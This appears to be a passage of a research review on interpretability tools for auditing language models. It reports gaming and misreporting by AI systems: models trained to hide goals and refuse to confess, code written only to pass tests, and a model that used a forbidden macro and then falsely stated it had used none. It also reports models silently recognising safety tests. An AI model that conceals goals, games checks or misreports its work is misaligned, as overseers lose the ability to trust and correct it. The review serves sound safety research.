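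In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and an investigator tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The investigator, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that Haiku knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

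The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE for this model on ordinary text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A typical winning agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read explanations that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive behind them.

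This is a large relative improvement, but agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. They also found few additional habits. The choice of layer mattered too, since an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but never reward models. The researchers used an earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no such finding to guide the choice.

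Whether an NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search all of it, they mostly looked in the later training stages, where they expected the problem to be, and adding an NLA raised their success rate. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search everything. They often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA brought them no benefit. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. If the data responsible for a behaviour exist and an auditor knows where to look, a keyword search may help more than any explanation of the network.

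*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden goal in an earlier version of this game. The teams could use several techniques, including SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and analysis of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much any one format contributed.

### AuditBench

Because one model with one motive is a narrow test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

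The investigator was again an AI agent, built on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ran 16 times for each model and tool, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
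| A helper that forces the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the text the model produces. They did no better than ordinary chat without another language model to write the inputs.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The two best tools of this type were activation oracles, which answer in sentences, and a form of steering, which only shows how the model replies when its activations are altered.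 Since steering offers no explanation to read, readability was not what set the better tools apart.

Labels did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and for one model in this group, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs. With SAE labels it succeeded in 8, because labels about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

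More often, a tool provided good evidence and the agent did no better. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, agents sometimes ignored the tool. They never tried raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Second, agents followed false leads, for example when models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. Third, some agents failed to see what the evidence meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. Its SAE labels included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

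A more capable agent might have made better use of such labels. AuditBench also appeared three months before Anthropic introduced NLAs, so it did not test them. Even so, it shows that a tool's score when tested alone is a poor predictor of how much the tool will help an investigator.

### Recognising a test without saying so

Developers test a model before release, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave after release if the model detects that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one transcript, it declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA explanation described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

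To measure this across many tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

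These rates are useful for comparing tests. They moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations where the researchers pushed the model's activations. More realistic prompts lowered the rates or left them unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

But a rate of 26% does not mean that the model was 26% confident, or that it recognised the test 26% of the time. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs, so there is nothing to calibrate the measure against. The rate also depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each explanation independently had the same chance *p* of mentioning a test, then:

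share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A share of 26% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.6%. At that *p*, checking 10 tokens would give a share of 6%, and checking 100 would give 45%. The share would still rise with the number of tokens for real explanations, which are not independent.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 mentioned the test more often than the NLA measure detected awareness of it. The replies were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 seldom included the relevant passage. Even explanations of tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test. A low rate is therefore not evidence that the model was unaware.

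Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test takes less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because the question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. They accept that linear probes might work as well.

People deciding whether to release a model also need to know whether its awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, which the explanations don't show. Researchers answered that question more directly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a direction linked to recognising tests, which required no readable explanation. NLA rates could help developers choose which tests to examine this way.

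Explanations can also draw attention to individual incidents. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shorthand for a block of code) after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader. The model's output contained no such reasoning.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

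In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested the same kinds of tools on behaviours that nobody had implanted. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Called with the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, usually as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. The names had led Gemma to treat 10 as the upper limit.

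For each behaviour, an AI investigator ran 10 to 15 experiments of this kind. The researchers turned some into claims that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded anything in between to reduce the chance that random variation put a claim in the wrong group. Renaming the parameters cut the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator selected each edit as worth trying. After removing claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

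An AI reader then saw the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or alter activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma:

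| What the reader had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the readers, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either, and including the discarded claims or allowing more consultations changed nothing. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but this also failed.

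The readers did pay attention to the interpretability tools. In an early run, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The reader had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the prompt explicitly required replies in natural language. The NLA explanations never distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the reader correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. In another case, Gemma had to look up a video streamer's goals and filled in the name "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

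The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely linked the two as cause and effect. Of 479 true claims that the researchers examined, the NLA explicitly stated the causal link for only three, or 0.6%. Checking the explanations for every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the reader could already infer from the transcript.

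The NLA also made Opus 4.8 more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. It seems to have treated a cause's absence from the explanations as evidence against that cause, and a human reader could easily make the same mistake.

These results are stronger evidence against describing activations one at a time than against using words. The sentence "Gemma is misled by the parameter names" states the cause clearly in ordinary English, and CHIVE reached that conclusion by running experiments. Causal graphs are designed to show causal links, but Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations.

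### Why the auditing games came out differently

Karvonen and colleagues think that implanted behaviours are unusually easy for these tools to find. A model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word in a conversation where the word never appears, so an investigator only has to look for concepts that don't belong. The natural behaviours in CHIVE had causes in the prompt, which the investigator could already see, and the difficulty was telling which part mattered.

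This account is convincing and suggests where NLAs could be useful. A case where a model learned a goal in training and never mentions it is more like the auditing game than the mistake about `randomNum`. But a goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter traces than one that researchers implanted in a short burst of training.

CHIVE also tests the tools where people need them least, since anyone who can query a model can simply try the edited prompt, and a complete investigation costs only $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues intend CHIVE as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test affected a model's behaviour. Failure on CHIVE suggests that the tools may also fail on those questions, but doesn't prove it.

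### Models trained to predict themselves

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to claims about their own responses. Both improved substantially on new claims and scored within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the transcript.

The models also improved at judging whether an answer would have changed without a hint in the prompt, a task they had not been trained on. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time when the hint was a user's opinion. Afterwards, it correctly identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer and gave false alarms in 9% of the others. The larger model identified only 11% of such cases but gave no false alarms.

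The models had probably learned what behaviour to expect of themselves rather than how to examine their own internals. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same claims, it predicted that behaviour just as well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had found that models generally explain themselves better than other models can. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training data to appear on such varied behaviours.

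They also trained the models to explain in words what caused their behaviour, and gave these explanations to other models that had to judge the claims. The explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Training on the same investigations did produce useful yes-or-no forecasts.

### When people read the explanations

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations on people. They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and formed hypotheses about how its behaviour changed during training. Some hypotheses came from single SAE features or groups of features with similar labels. Others came from a language model that read summaries of the games.

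Three experts rated 54 hypotheses. They found 90% of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, compared with 85% of those from grouped features and 63% of those from single features. Then 32 participants judged which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and one about the model posing as an emperor raised it by 35. Only one of the hypotheses from summaries helped the participants, although the experts had rated that group highest.

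Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are rough. The passages were also short, which put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. But the study gives good reason to distrust ratings of how helpful an explanation seems.

The study also gives reason to doubt that AI judges can stand in for human readers. A hypothesis that the model had begun switching into foreign languages raised AI judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's accuracy by 28. Yan and colleagues note that several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign words. The SAE belonged to Gemma, which was processing games played by a Qwen model, so the study tests whether labels help people recognise patterns in text rather than understand the network that produced it.

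Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, showed 18 computer science students heat maps, plots and causal graphs, each with an AI-written explanation. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and experts 100%. The researchers conclude that the text helped close the gap between novices and experts. However, no group saw the graphics without the text, and the questions may have been easy. Some students found the main causal graph overwhelming. The students did not have to make a decision about a model.

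### Formats compared on the same task

Researchers have rarely compared programs, causal graphs and sets of examples with words on the same task. As one exception, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to explain concepts inside text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's occupation from a short biography. One explanation listed the five words that activated a concept most strongly, and the other gave a label chosen from a language model's suggestions. AI readers then predicted the classifier's answers on new texts.

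The lists of words generally led to better predictions than the labels. This suggests that examples work better than summaries, but the labels were weaker than those in current use because their author had not seen what activated each concept. The explanations improved predictions only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0". When the real names were visible, the AI readers seem to have ignored the explanations and solved the task themselves. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently.

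The earlier studies with human participants compared closely related formats, such as ordinary and structured labels, or photographs and synthetic images. None asked participants to find a fault in a model or to decide whether to release one.

### Evidence for each decision

NLAs are too slow to monitor a model in heavy use, but SAE features take less compute and can reveal problems early. Yan and colleagues compared a successful Diplomacy training run with one that stalled. A feature for correctly ending a phase of the game differed between the two runs from the sixth training step, three steps before their scores diverged. But the researchers found this feature after the fact, in only two runs, and simply counting the relevant commands might have revealed the same problem.

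For repair, labels alone did poorly in the tests on GPT-2 XL, and the better evidence comes from interventions.

| Decision | What has evidence behind it | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an odd behaviour | Prompt edits; NLA descriptions as leads, checked against training data | $1–2 for an automated set of prompt edits; up to 500 tokens for each NLA description | Accepting a plausible cause without checking it |
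| Find a hidden goal | Black-box tools; training-data search; NLA descriptions when the data are out of reach | Many queries to the model; training an NLA for it | Most audits with an NLA alone still fail, and implanted goals may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Judge a safety test before release | NLA descriptions to compare tests; steering to see whether awareness changes behaviour | 50 descriptions per transcript | Treating a relative rate as a measure of what the model believes |
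| Predict the effect of a new prompt | Running the prompt; a model trained on earlier experiments | A few queries; about $26,000 to generate one training set | Trusting forecasts about unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
| Monitor a model in use | Linear probes; possibly SAE features | A few thousand multiplications per token for a probe | Missing problems that nobody trained the probe to detect |
| Repair a fault | Interventions, guided by a causal graph where one exists | One to two hours to read a graph, and longer to test it | Side effects on inputs that nobody tested |
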